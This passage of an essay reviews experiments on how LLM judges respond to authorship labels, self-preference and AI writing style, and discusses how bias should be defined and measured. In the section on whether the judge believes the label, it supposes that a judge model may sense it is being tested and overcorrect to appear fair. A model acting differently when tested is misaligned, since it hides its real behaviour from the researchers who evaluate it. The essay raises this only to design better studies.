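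Another exercise bans the letter "e", a rule anyone can check by counting. GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models chose that version 29% of the time when it was credited to GPT-4 and 64% when it was credited to a human, and GPT-4o Mini's output included the false claim that the text had no "e". People chose it 39% of the time when it was credited to GPT-4 and 18% when it was credited to a human, but with only about 30 people in each group, this difference could be chance.

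Haverals and Martin used three language models to code the explanations. When a judge mentioned rule-following under both sets of labels, it switched which passage the argument supported 30% of the time. For arguments about clarity, the figure was only 9%. When this happened, the judge almost always changed its choice too. The judge wrote its reasons after choosing, so these reversals don't reveal how it decided. A judge swayed by the label would still have to give reasons for its choice. The reversals still matter to writers who use a judge's comments to revise a text, because the advice may depend on the stated author.

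### Three judges and a filename

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov tested a less conspicuous label, the filename. He used four of his own texts: an article about junior chess, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer and part of a book. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either plain or attributed the document to a person (Sergey or Chen) or to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored each text 152 times under each filename.

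Popov's main test compares the files with AI names against the average of the plain file and Sergey's. AI names lowered the score by 0.09 points for Sol and 0.20 for Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Sonnet. Sonnet therefore appears to prefer AI authors in this test, but comparing against the plain filename alone, which his published estimates also allow, gives a different result.

| Judge | AI names | Sergey | Chen |
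|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Sonnet scored the AI-named files the same as Sergey's. It appeared to prefer AI because it marked down the file with no name, which makes up half of the comparison. A label effect is always relative to some other label, and having no label isn't necessarily neutral.

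For a second study, models from the three families wrote 90 texts, one per family for each of 30 briefs. This time Popov compared AI names only with human names. All three judges gave texts lower scores under AI names, by 0.11 points for Sol, 0.12 for Sonnet and 0.13 for Argon.

### What a small average can hide

The effect on a particular text can be much larger than the average of a tenth of a point. The next table shows how much higher Sonnet scored each of Popov's own texts when the filename credited Claude instead of ChatGPT or Gemini.

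| Text | Effect of Claude's name (points) |
|---|---|
| Exam answer | +0.75 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 |
| Chess article | −0.49 |
| Book extract | −0.56 |
| Average | −0.10 |

Sonnet's own name raised its score for one text a lot and lowered its scores for two others, which the slightly negative average doesn't show. Argon's scores followed a similar pattern with Chen's name. Compared with Sergey's name, it lowered the book extract's score by 0.35 points and raised the exam answer's by 0.24, for an average change of −0.05.

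Popov divides the label effect into a persistent part, which is the same for every text, and a part specific to each text. For Sonnet and the human texts, their standard deviations were 0.11 and 0.22 points. The persistent share of the variance is therefore

0.11² / (0.11² + 0.22²) = 20%.

On the AI texts, it was 18% for Sonnet and about 63% for the other two judges. Adding a tenth of a point to every text with an AI name would therefore correct little of Sonnet's label effect.

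The variation also makes the results for the four human texts less certain than they look. The published 95% interval for Sonnet's +0.12 runs from 0.10 to 0.15, but it reflects repeated scoring of the same four texts. An interval based on how much the effect differs between texts runs from about −0.17 to 0.41, so the result is weak evidence of how a fifth text would be affected. The figures from the second study are more reliable because they allow for differences between the 30 briefs.

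How a judge receives the text may also matter. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service he used to reach the models removes filenames from uploads. In a small extra test with the exam answer, Claude's name in the prompt raised Sonnet's score from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened an uploaded file instead, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

### Text from the judge's own family

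Popov also used the 90 AI texts to test for family preference in current models, using a crossed design to estimate how much extra each judge gave its own family's text. The first column of figures shows this estimate for files with no author's name.

| Judge | Own family's text, no name | AI name instead of human name | Own name instead of a rival's, on own family's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
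| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | −0.13 | +0.16 |

Sol, Argon and Sonnet all mark text down when it carries an AI name. Sol and Argon also favour text from their own families, but Sonnet does not. The text's content matters more than the filename for all three. The first column is only a rough guide to bias because, with three judges, one judge's unusual taste changes the estimates for the other two.

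Adding Sol's name to text from its own model family made almost no difference to Sol's score, so Sol's preference for that text doesn't depend on being told who wrote it.

### Health advice, search results and story plans

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the label and the true author separately. They collected professionals' answers to health questions, had GPT-4o write answers of similar length and format, and presented both kinds under human and AI labels. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated how trustworthy the answers were. All eight rated answers higher under the human label, though not every difference was statistically significant. Averaged over both labels, all eight also rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals'.

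So the same judges penalised the AI label and preferred the AI text, as did forty people. On a five-point scale, the people rated answers 3.80 on average when they were labelled as human-written and 3.67 when they were labelled as AI-written. But they rated the professionals' answers 3.62 and GPT-4o's 3.85. Since people also preferred GPT-4o's answers, those answers may simply have been better, and the models' preference for them isn't clear evidence of a style effect.

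In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and two smaller models answer questions from search results and cite the documents they used. Only one document per question held the answer. Llama 3 reworded documents to make AI versions, and the researchers tagged each document as human or AI, sometimes falsely. On one set of 500 questions, the models cited the right document 7 to 10 percentage points more often when it was tagged as human and the others as AI than when the tags were reversed. Without tags, the models' citation rates for the human and AI versions of the right document differed by at most two points.

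Abolghasemi and colleagues present models' preference for text tagged as human-written as a competing hypothesis to earlier findings that models prefer AI content. But both can be true, because the earlier findings concern unlabeled text.

Other labels distinguish between models instead of between people and AI. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote ten blog posts and judged all 30. Claude's name generally helped a post and Gemini's hurt it. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18% under Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 11% of the time under its own name and 51% under Claude's. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. The effect may depend more on each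 name's reputation. Ten posts per model is a small sample.

To keep models' reputations from affecting the ratings, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, labeled work only as the judge's own or another language model's, without naming any models. They also removed writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing stories. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and the same models rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence.

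Judges rated selections labelled "own" 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than selections labelled "other", whether or not they had made the selections themselves. Most judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other", but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other". Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference once Chae and colleagues had controlled for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

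The same label can raise one score and lower another. When the models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Popov found that a judge's own name had a much weaker effect, at least for Sol and Sonnet. This may be because "your own selection" is unambiguous, whereas a judge that reads a filename has to connect the name "Claude" or "ChatGPT" with itself. The tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

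### Are models more easily swayed than people?

Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify a human bias, because the 13 models they tested reacted 2.5 times as strongly as people did. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports the opposite for comments that contained logical fallacies. People were more easily misled when the comments were labeled as written by a human, alone or with AI help. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed comparatively stable across labels.

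The task may explain the difference, since whether an argument is fallacious is less a matter of taste than whether a passage sounds Cockney. But models also misjudged the banned letter "e", which isn't a matter of taste. It could also matter that the judges in *Label Over Logic?* are newer than some of those tested on Queneau.

Human readers don't penalize the AI label consistently either. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 American readers one of two short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and credited it to a person, to Claude or to nobody. The average rating out of seven was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a difference within the margin of error. The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write, with typical estimates of 148 minutes for the human author and 6 for the AI.

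The count of 254 readers leaves out 43 of the original 300 who couldn't say who the stated author was. People can overlook or forget a label, whereas a model has it in the prompt when it answers. Part of the gap between people and models in the Queneau experiment may therefore come from inattention rather than a difference in attitude.

### Why a label test can't detect a style effect

A label test can't show whether a judge prefers AI prose, because style cancels out along with quality. The next table shows three invented judges comparing equally good texts. The judges differ in their preference for AI style, but labels affect them all by 0.72 log odds, the estimate for the models in the Queneau experiment.

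| Invented judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes AI style | 80% | 66% | 89% | 23 |
| Indifferent to style | 50% | 33% | 67% | 34 |
| Dislikes AI style | 20% | 11% | 34% | 23 |

The first and third judges have opposite style preferences but the same score in the last column. The second has no style preference but appears the most biased, because a fixed change in log odds changes a rate most when the rate starts near 50%. A researcher studying style needs to use the unlabelled column and control for the quality gap another way, such as with a content-preserving rewrite.

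So evidence that judges penalise AI labels doesn't refute evidence that they prefer AI text when nobody names the author. A judge that ignores labels can still be influenced by style. The label and style effects can also cancel out. If the AI label lowered the first judge's log odds of choosing AI text by 1.39 instead of 0.72, the judge would choose AI text half the time under true labels and look impartial.

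Hiding authors' names from judges, as is usually advised, removes the label effect but leaves any style effect in place. In the second Queneau study, the models chose the AI passage 40% of the time with true labels and 55% of the time without labels. If a judge already overrates AI text, human writers competing with it may do worse without labels.

### Does the judge believe the label?

A judge model may treat a label as a hint about which answer the experimenter wants, or as a sign that it is being tested for bias, rather than simply as information about who wrote the text. If it responds as if it is being tested, it might ignore the label or overcorrect to appear fair, and the experiment would then understate the label's effect in ordinary use.

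The models that read Queneau saw a human label and an AI label side by side, which made the purpose of the experiment fairly easy to guess, but they still penalised the AI label heavily. Popov's filenames were a less obvious cue and had much smaller effects, although he also used different models and a different task.

Hint-taking is harder to rule out. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human approval has taught models to defer to people, and such a model might choose the passage labeled as human-written without rating it better. But a label that mentions an award-winning AI seems to hint that the AI text is good, and the models still preferred the passage labeled as human-written.

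If judges treat labels as claims about who wrote the text, they should discount the ones they can see are false. The Queneau studies offer slight evidence of this, because true labels changed the AI preference rate more than swapped labels did. Compared with the unlabelled rate, true labels lowered it by 19.6 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second, while swapped labels raised it by 14.7 and 11.2. Some models may have recognised Queneau's text, but the differences are close to the margin of error. Chae and colleagues found that true and false labels worked equally well, though a list of story elements gives a judge little to check a label against.

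A more direct test would ask each judge who wrote the text, as Todasco and Cesare asked their readers. If the label effect appeared only in judges that named the stated author, belief in the label would be the likely cause. The question would have to come after the verdict, because asking it first would draw attention to the label.

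## When a model's preference counts as bias

A model can rate text lower when it is labeled as AI-written and still prefer AI-written text when there are no labels. Whether that model is biased toward AI depends on the definition of "bias", which has varied across experiments so far. The table compares the experiments' designs.

| Design and example | Held fixed | Varied | Quality standard | Effect estimated | Main threat |
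|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choosers: Laurito and colleagues | The pairs of texts | Whether people or models choose | Blind human choices | Models' preference for AI text beyond people's | A few people may miss real merits |
| Matched résumés: *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* | The candidate | Who writes the summary | Text features and human ratings | Preference for the judge's own summary | The summaries contain different facts |
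| Rewriting: Mahbub and Feng | The answer's substance | Its wording | Answer key | Self-preference that depends on wording | The rewrite may change the quality |
| Answer key: Chen and colleagues | The question | Whose answer is correct | Answer key | Preference for the judge's own wrong answers | The judge may not know the answer |
| Panel of judges: Spiliopoulou and colleagues | The texts | Which model judges | Human or model scores | Extra credit for the judge's own text | All the judges may share a bias |
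| Stand-in errors: Roytburg and colleagues | The question, judge and opponent | Who wrote the losing answer | Answer key or other models | Excess preference for the judge's own errors | One losing answer may be worse than the other |
| Label swaps: *The human-authorship halo* | The text | The stated author | None needed | Label effect | The style effect stays hidden |

Only the studies with human choosers, résumés or labels measure a preference between human and AI writers. The other four measure how judges treat their own text compared with other models' text.

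### What the experiments mean by bias

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) define bias more broadly than the common sense of error or unfairness. They define it as a violation of a symmetry standard, a rule that two things should get the same treatment. They consider some violations harmless, such as a cancer model that gives more false alarms about prostate cancer to men than to women. A bias is a problem, in their view, when it misrepresents the facts, treats someone unfairly or departs from the way a decision should be made. The experiments imply at least six definitions of bias, which differ in what they require to be equal.

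The simplest standard is that an unbiased judge chooses AI and human texts equally often. Xu, Li and Jiang start from this standard in their résumé study, but warn that unequal rates may reflect a difference in quality. Laurito and colleagues instead consider a model biased if it picks AI text more often than people do.

With an answer key, the standard is that a judge should pick the correct answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues show how totals can hide mistakes here. They start with how often a judge picks its own answer, subtract how often that answer is better, and split the difference into two parts:

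net bias = P(own is worse) × P(picks own | own is worse) − P(own is better) × P(picks rival's | own is better).

They call the two parts unearned credit and unrecognized merit, and one can cancel the other. Suppose a judge's own answer is better than a rival's in 60 of 100 pairs. If the judge picks the rival's answer in 12 of those 60 and its own in 12 of the other 40, it picks its own answer 60 times. It has no net bias, but it has made 24 mistakes. In Mahbub and Feng's reading test, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answers 73% of the time, although they were better only 66% of the time. That 7-point difference is also a net figure, so DeepSeek-V3 could have been wrong on much more than 7% of the pairs.

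Roytburg and colleagues define bias as how much more a judge favours its own inferior answers than equally poor answers from other models.

A causal definition requires that changing the author, and nothing else, leaves the verdict the same. Label tests apply this to the stated author.

Laurito and colleagues also define a judge as discriminating if its choices follow the candidates' identity and that identity is no guide to anything else relevant to the choice. They use a stronger preference for AI text than people have as evidence of discrimination, but it isn't part of the definition.

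### Five hard cases

These invented cases show where the definitions disagree. Nobody tells the judge who wrote the texts in any of them.

- **Kettle.** A shopping assistant compares two listings for the same kettle, with the same facts and price. It always picks the AI-written listing, while people pick each listing half the time.
- **Clarity.** A teacher asks which of two essays is clearer. The AI essay is, and both the judge and human readers always pick it.
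- **Wrong answer.** An AI solution to a maths problem is polished but wrong, and a student's solution is clumsy but right. The judge picks the wrong one as often as people do, and would pick it just as often if a person had written it.
- **Missed merit.** A human-written proof has a gap that people overlook. The judge notices it and always picks the sound AI proof, while people pick each proof half the time.
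- **Applicant pool.** An employer pairs applicants whose cover letters sound AI-written with applicants whose letters don't. The first kind turn out to be better workers in 70% of pairs. The judge goes by style alone and always picks them, while recruiters pick them half the time.

The table shows whether the judge is biased toward AI by each definition. A dash means that the definition doesn't apply.

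| Definition | Kettle | Clarity | Wrong answer | Missed merit | Applicant pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal selection rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excess over human choosers | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Departure from the correct answer | – | No | Yes | No | Yes, in 30% of pairs |
| Excess over an equally poor rival | – | – | No | – | Yes |
| Effect of a stated author | No | No | No | No | No |
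| Tracks identity without relevant features | Yes | No | Depends | No | No |

If we measure bias by selection rates, the judge is biased in every case, including the two where it chose the better text. Selection rates show which texts win, which is what an applicant needs to know, but not whether the winning texts were better.

If bias means a mistake, comparing judges with people misclassifies two of them. It treats the judge that chose the wrong maths answer as unbiased, because people were swayed by the same polish, and the judge that found the gap in the proof as biased, because people disagreed with it.

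In the kettle case, the customer gets the same kettle for the same price whichever listing wins, so neither choice would be a mistake under an answer key. But the seller with the losing listing loses every sale. A preference can therefore be unfair to competitors without making the decision worse for the person who relies on it.

In the maths problem, the judge is wrong because the answer it prefers is polished, not because of who wrote it. Its choices may still correlate with authorship, depending on the other answers it judges. If models write nearly all of the polished wrong answers, human writers will lose far more often, even though the judge would treat an equally polished human answer the same way.

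### Choosing a thing by its description

The kettle and clarity cases also differ in what the judge is choosing. Clarity is a quality of the essay itself, but a listing is only evidence about the kettle, so the listing's wording should affect the choice only as far as it indicates what the customer will get.

Laurito and colleagues study the second kind of choice. They presume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that AI prose doesn't indicate a better product, paper or film. On that view, a model that chooses by prose either makes a bad inference or has a "brute" preference for AI authorship that doesn't serve its task. A study that asked which description was better written would need a different argument, because the judge should then assess the prose itself.

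The same pair of texts can test for both a reasonable preference and a bias. Suppose a person and a model each write an abstract for the same paper. A researcher asks a judge model which abstract is clearer and, in a separate session, which paper belongs in a literature review. The judge might reasonably pick the AI abstract 80% of the time for clarity. For the review, it should pick each abstract about half the time, since both describe the same paper. If it still picks the AI abstract 80% of the time, it is probably judging the research by how well the abstract is written.

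Résumés fall between the two, because a summary describes a person but can also be a sample of their writing.

### Taste or inference?

Economists distinguish two reasons for discrimination that fit this problem well. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated it as a taste. An employer with such a taste acts as if hiring from a particular group had an extra cost, and will turn down a better worker to avoid it. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps described an employer who has no such taste but can't observe ability directly, and so uses group membership as a clue. Economists call this statistical discrimination. In a simple version of his model, the employer predicts

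quality = w × individual score + (1 − w) × group average,

where w is between 0 and 1 and rises as the individual score becomes more reliable.

Suppose sellers with AI-written listings have an average reliability of 6 out of 10, and other sellers average 5. A judge compares one seller of each kind, and both have a customer rating of 7. If only a few customers left ratings, w might be 0.5, and the judge would predict 6.5 for the seller with the AI-written listing and 6.0 for the other. With hundreds of ratings, w might be 0.9, and the predictions would be 6.9 and 6.8, so the gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1. A taste for AI-written text worth half a point would add the same amount in both cases.

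A researcher can give the judge better direct information about the quality of each text and see whether its preference for AI text shrinks. If it does, the judge was probably using style as a clue to quality. That clue may still have been misleading, because the judge's estimates of the average quality of AI and human text could be wrong.

Matched pairs alone can't show whether a model prefers a wording out of taste or because it infers something about the product from it. In the kettle case, the researcher has made sure that the wording carries no information about the product. In a real market, a careful listing may come from a careful seller, and a judge that had learned this correctly would still prefer the more careful of two listings for the same kettle. Likewise, experiments that put different names on the same CV can show that the name changed the decision but not why.

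In the applicant pool, the judge picks the better worker in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so an employer who knows nothing else about the applicants is better off using it. In the other 30%, the better worker loses because their letter doesn't sound AI-written. Laurito's definition doesn't count this as discrimination, because the style is relevant evidence of who the better worker is. The excluded applicants may reasonably object that the employer should have looked at their work.

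Whether a preference counts as bias also depends on the pool. If the same judge were used for a task where AI style predicted nothing, and kept its learned preference for that style, it would be discriminating by Laurito's definition too.

Beliefs can produce their own evidence, as Kenneth Arrow argued in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973). If employers expect little from a group, its members have less reason to invest in skills, and the expectation comes true. Something similar could happen with AI prose. Once applicants learn that judges reward it, the keenest will start using it, and those who don't will more often be people who didn't prepare or couldn't pay for a good model. AI style would then start to predict better applicants. Laurito and colleagues similarly note that bias can cause disparities that later become the basis for statistically valid discrimination.

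Laurito and colleagues also discuss whether competition would remove the bias. Becker's theory implies that under perfect competition, biased employers eventually lose their influence, because others can hire the good workers they turn away. They note that in later economic models with imperfect markets, discrimination can last. AI judges could be such a case, because if most employers screen with the same few models, there may be nobody left to hire the people those models overlook.

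### Can authorship be separated from style?

The causal definition assumes that a researcher can change authorship without changing anything else. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense for categories such as race and sex, and their arguments are relevant to AI authorship too.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that we often can't isolate a category's effect by holding its features constant. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that you can change one cause without disturbing how the others work. In their view, this assumption fails when features partly make up a category instead of resulting from it. In their analogy, Sunday Mass and the Pope's role are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of being Catholic with those things held constant.

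Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, applies a similar view to algorithms. If certain statistical patterns make up the social position of a racial group, then an algorithm that acts on those patterns is acting on race, even if it never receives anyone's race as an input.

One could say the same about AI writing. If stock phrases, tidy structure and a confident tone are part of what makes prose AI writing, then a judge that rewards them is rewarding AI writing, and there is no further effect of authorship to look for. Controlling for a confident tone, as the résumé regression does, would then remove part of the preference being measured. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) discusses this as the problem of a "bad control".

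The comparison with race is limited, though, because researchers can vary a text's origin, wording and label separately, which they can't do with a person's race, upbringing and social position. A person can write in a typical AI style, an editor can remove that style from AI text, and an experimenter can put either label on either text. A judge may still guess the origin from the wording, however.

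Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend causal models even for race. Their example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say the redness caused the peck, although nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. They argue that race can likewise be a cause at a general level, made up of more specific features. A researcher who wants to measure its effect has to list those features, and others can then dispute the list.

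One researcher might define "written by AI" only by who produced the words, while another might also include typical AI phrasing. They would be measuring different effects, and both could be right. But treating "written by AI" as a general cause is useful only if its specific versions have similar effects. In the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4's product descriptions beat the human ones much more often than GPT-3.5's did. Because the effect varied with the writing model, an average over several models may not apply to a new one.

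Cues also differ in how much they change what a judge believes about authorship. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, calls this effect the "first stage" and argues that economists should measure it. Suppose a label raises the share of texts that a judge thinks are AI-written from 30% to 80% and lowers the average score by 4 points. The label changed the judge's belief for only half of the texts, so if it affects scores only through that belief, believing that a text is AI-written lowers its score by 8 points on average. Without measuring the first stage, researchers couldn't tell whether a label left scores unchanged because judges ignored it or because their beliefs about authorship don't affect their scores.

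### Is style part of quality?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) conclude that a study of discrimination needs a theory of just treatment, including a view about which similarities between people entitle them to the same treatment. For writing, this means deciding which features of a text should affect a model's preference.

A defender of AI judges can argue that style should count because an essay, report or story is better when it reads well. Teachers give marks for clarity and organisation. Xu, Li and Jiang define the quality of a résumé summary by its clarity, coherence, fluency and organisation, all of which depend on how someone writes. If style is part of quality, two texts with different styles may never be equal in quality, and a "style effect at equal quality" would be impossible to measure.

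Some style is part of a text's quality, but that doesn't mean all of it is. Headings can help someone find an instruction in a manual, while a stock phrase such as "proven track record" gives an employer no information. The features that matter depend on the task. Once researchers have identified them, they can hold those features equal and vary the rest.

A model can also give too much weight to a feature that matters, such as clarity. To test for this, a researcher could give some people the AI wording of an explanation and others the human wording, then ask both groups questions about it. If 82% of answers are correct with the AI wording and 80% with the human wording, the AI version is slightly clearer. A model that rated it 3 points higher out of ten would be giving it much more credit than that small difference justifies.

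Stories are a harder case, because no comprehension test can show whether a story is good. If a judge prefers a style that most readers find dull, the preference could be defended as a difference in taste. Whether that defence works depends on what the judge is for. A publisher who wants to sell books has good reason to treat readers' taste as the standard, and a judge with other preferences is then a bad guide, whether or not we call it biased. Someone who thinks literary merit is independent of what readers enjoy will not accept that standard, and no experiment can settle the disagreement.

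### Checking how the choices turn out

When a judge chooses people or products, a researcher can later measure how they perform. Becker suggested this approach, now called an outcome test. If a judge holds AI-assisted applicants to a lower standard, the weakest ones it accepts should perform worse than the weakest unaided applicants it accepts.

Employers usually know how the accepted applicants did on average, but that average depends on everyone the judge accepted, not just the borderline cases. An invented example shows how misleading this average can be. Each applicant in the example has a known chance of doing the job well.

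| Chance of doing well | AI-assisted applicants | Unaided applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 50 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |

One judge accepts everyone with a chance of at least 60%. Another does the same for unaided applicants but accepts AI-assisted ones at 50%.

| Judge | AI-assisted: average success | AI-assisted: weakest accepted | Unaided: average success | Unaided: weakest accepted |
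|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard for both | 75% | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| Lower standard for AI | 67% | 50% | 66% | 60% |

Comparing the average results of the applicants each judge selects gives the wrong impression of both judges, because the AI-assisted group contains more very strong applicants, who raise its average under either judge. The AI-assisted applicants selected by the fair judge do better by 9 points, so it seems to have set them a higher standard. The judge that favours AI gets almost equal averages, so it seems fair.

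The solution is to compare marginal cases, the applicants who only just got in. This is easier with a language model than with a human recruiter, because the model can score every applicant. The employer can then compare applicants of both kinds who scored just above the cutoff. But there may be too few of them to judge, as with the workers who owed their jobs to the writing software in the field experiment by Wiles and colleagues.

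An employer also needs a measure of success that doesn't share the judge's bias. If the model that screened the applicants also grades their reports at work, it may favor AI prose both times. An outcome test can't help with the kettle, because the customer gets the same product either way.

### A combined experiment

Each design leaves out something that another measures, so a researcher could combine them. The experiment below varies a text's author, wording and label, and adds human ratings.

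For each of many topics, the researcher collects one short explanation by a person and one by a model. A skilled editor rewrites every explanation in plain wording, and an unrelated model rewrites it in typical AI wording. All the versions are rewrites, so none has the advantage of being the original. Fact-checkers confirm that each pair of rewrites makes the same claims. Every version gets a human label in one session and an AI label in another. The judge model comes from a different developer than the writing and rewriting models, which keeps self-preference and family preference out of the first results.

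The table shows invented average scores out of 100. The readers rate the texts without labels, and each reader sees only one version of an explanation.

| Original author | Wording | Judge, human label | Judge, AI label | Blind readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Plain | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Person | AI-typical | 68 | 64 | 62 |
| Model | Plain | 64 | 60 | 63 |
| Model | AI-typical | 72 | 68 | 65 |

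The judge's four scores for AI-typical wording average 68, and its four scores for plain wording average 60, so AI-typical wording raises the score by 8 points. Scores for the model's explanations average 66, and scores for the person's average 62. Both averages cover the same wordings and labels, so this 4-point difference mostly reflects what the explanations contain. The AI label lowers the average score by 4 points, from 66 to 62.

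The readers also gave the model's explanations 3 points more and the AI-typical wording 2 points more. A judge may respond more strongly than people to the same difference in quality, so we can't simply subtract these figures from the judge's. To measure this, the researcher adds a factual error to some extra copies. Suppose readers take off 10 points for the error and the judge takes off 15. If the judge is also 1.5 times as sensitive to other kinds of quality, multiplying the readers' figures by 1.5 gives the effects we would expect from an unbiased judge.

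| Change | Effect on judge | Effect on readers | Expected effect on judge | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's explanation instead of a person's | +4 | +3 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| AI-typical instead of plain wording | +8 | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| AI label instead of human label | −4 | – | 0 | −4 |

The content of the explanations accounts for almost all of the judge's preference for the model as an author. The wording accounts for only 3 of its 8 points. The label should have no effect because it doesn't change the text.

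A simpler experiment that compared only the model's explanation in AI-typical wording with the person's in plain wording would have missed most of this. The model's explanation scores 12 points higher when both have the same label and 8 points higher when both have their true labels. Neither figure alone shows that the judge overrates AI wording by 5 points and penalises the AI label by 4.

The averages could also hide cases where the label's effect depends on the wording. Here the AI label lowers every text's score by 4 points. If it had lowered the scores of plain texts by 2 points and AI-typical texts by 6, the average would still be −4, but the judge would be reacting more strongly to the label when the wording made it believable. The full table shows the difference. Asking the judge afterwards who it thinks wrote each text would help confirm that explanation.

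The human ratings have to be precise, because multiplying them by 1.5 also multiplies their errors. If the readers' 2 points for wording could be off by 3 points either way, the expected effect could be off by 4.5. The 5 points left over could then be anything from 0.5 to 9.5, even if the judge's scores and the 1.5 were exact. The researcher would therefore need many readers and topics, and several human writers so that the result doesn't depend on one person's style.

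To study self-preference, the researcher would add more writing models and have each one judge all the texts (a crossed panel). Any self-preference would be separate from the 5 points for AI wording, because those come from a judge that wrote none of the texts.

The task still determines how many of the points for wording count as bias. If the judge is grading explanations for people to read, 3 of the 8 points are fair credit for better writing and 5 are bias. If the texts are listings for the same kettle, all 8 points are bias.
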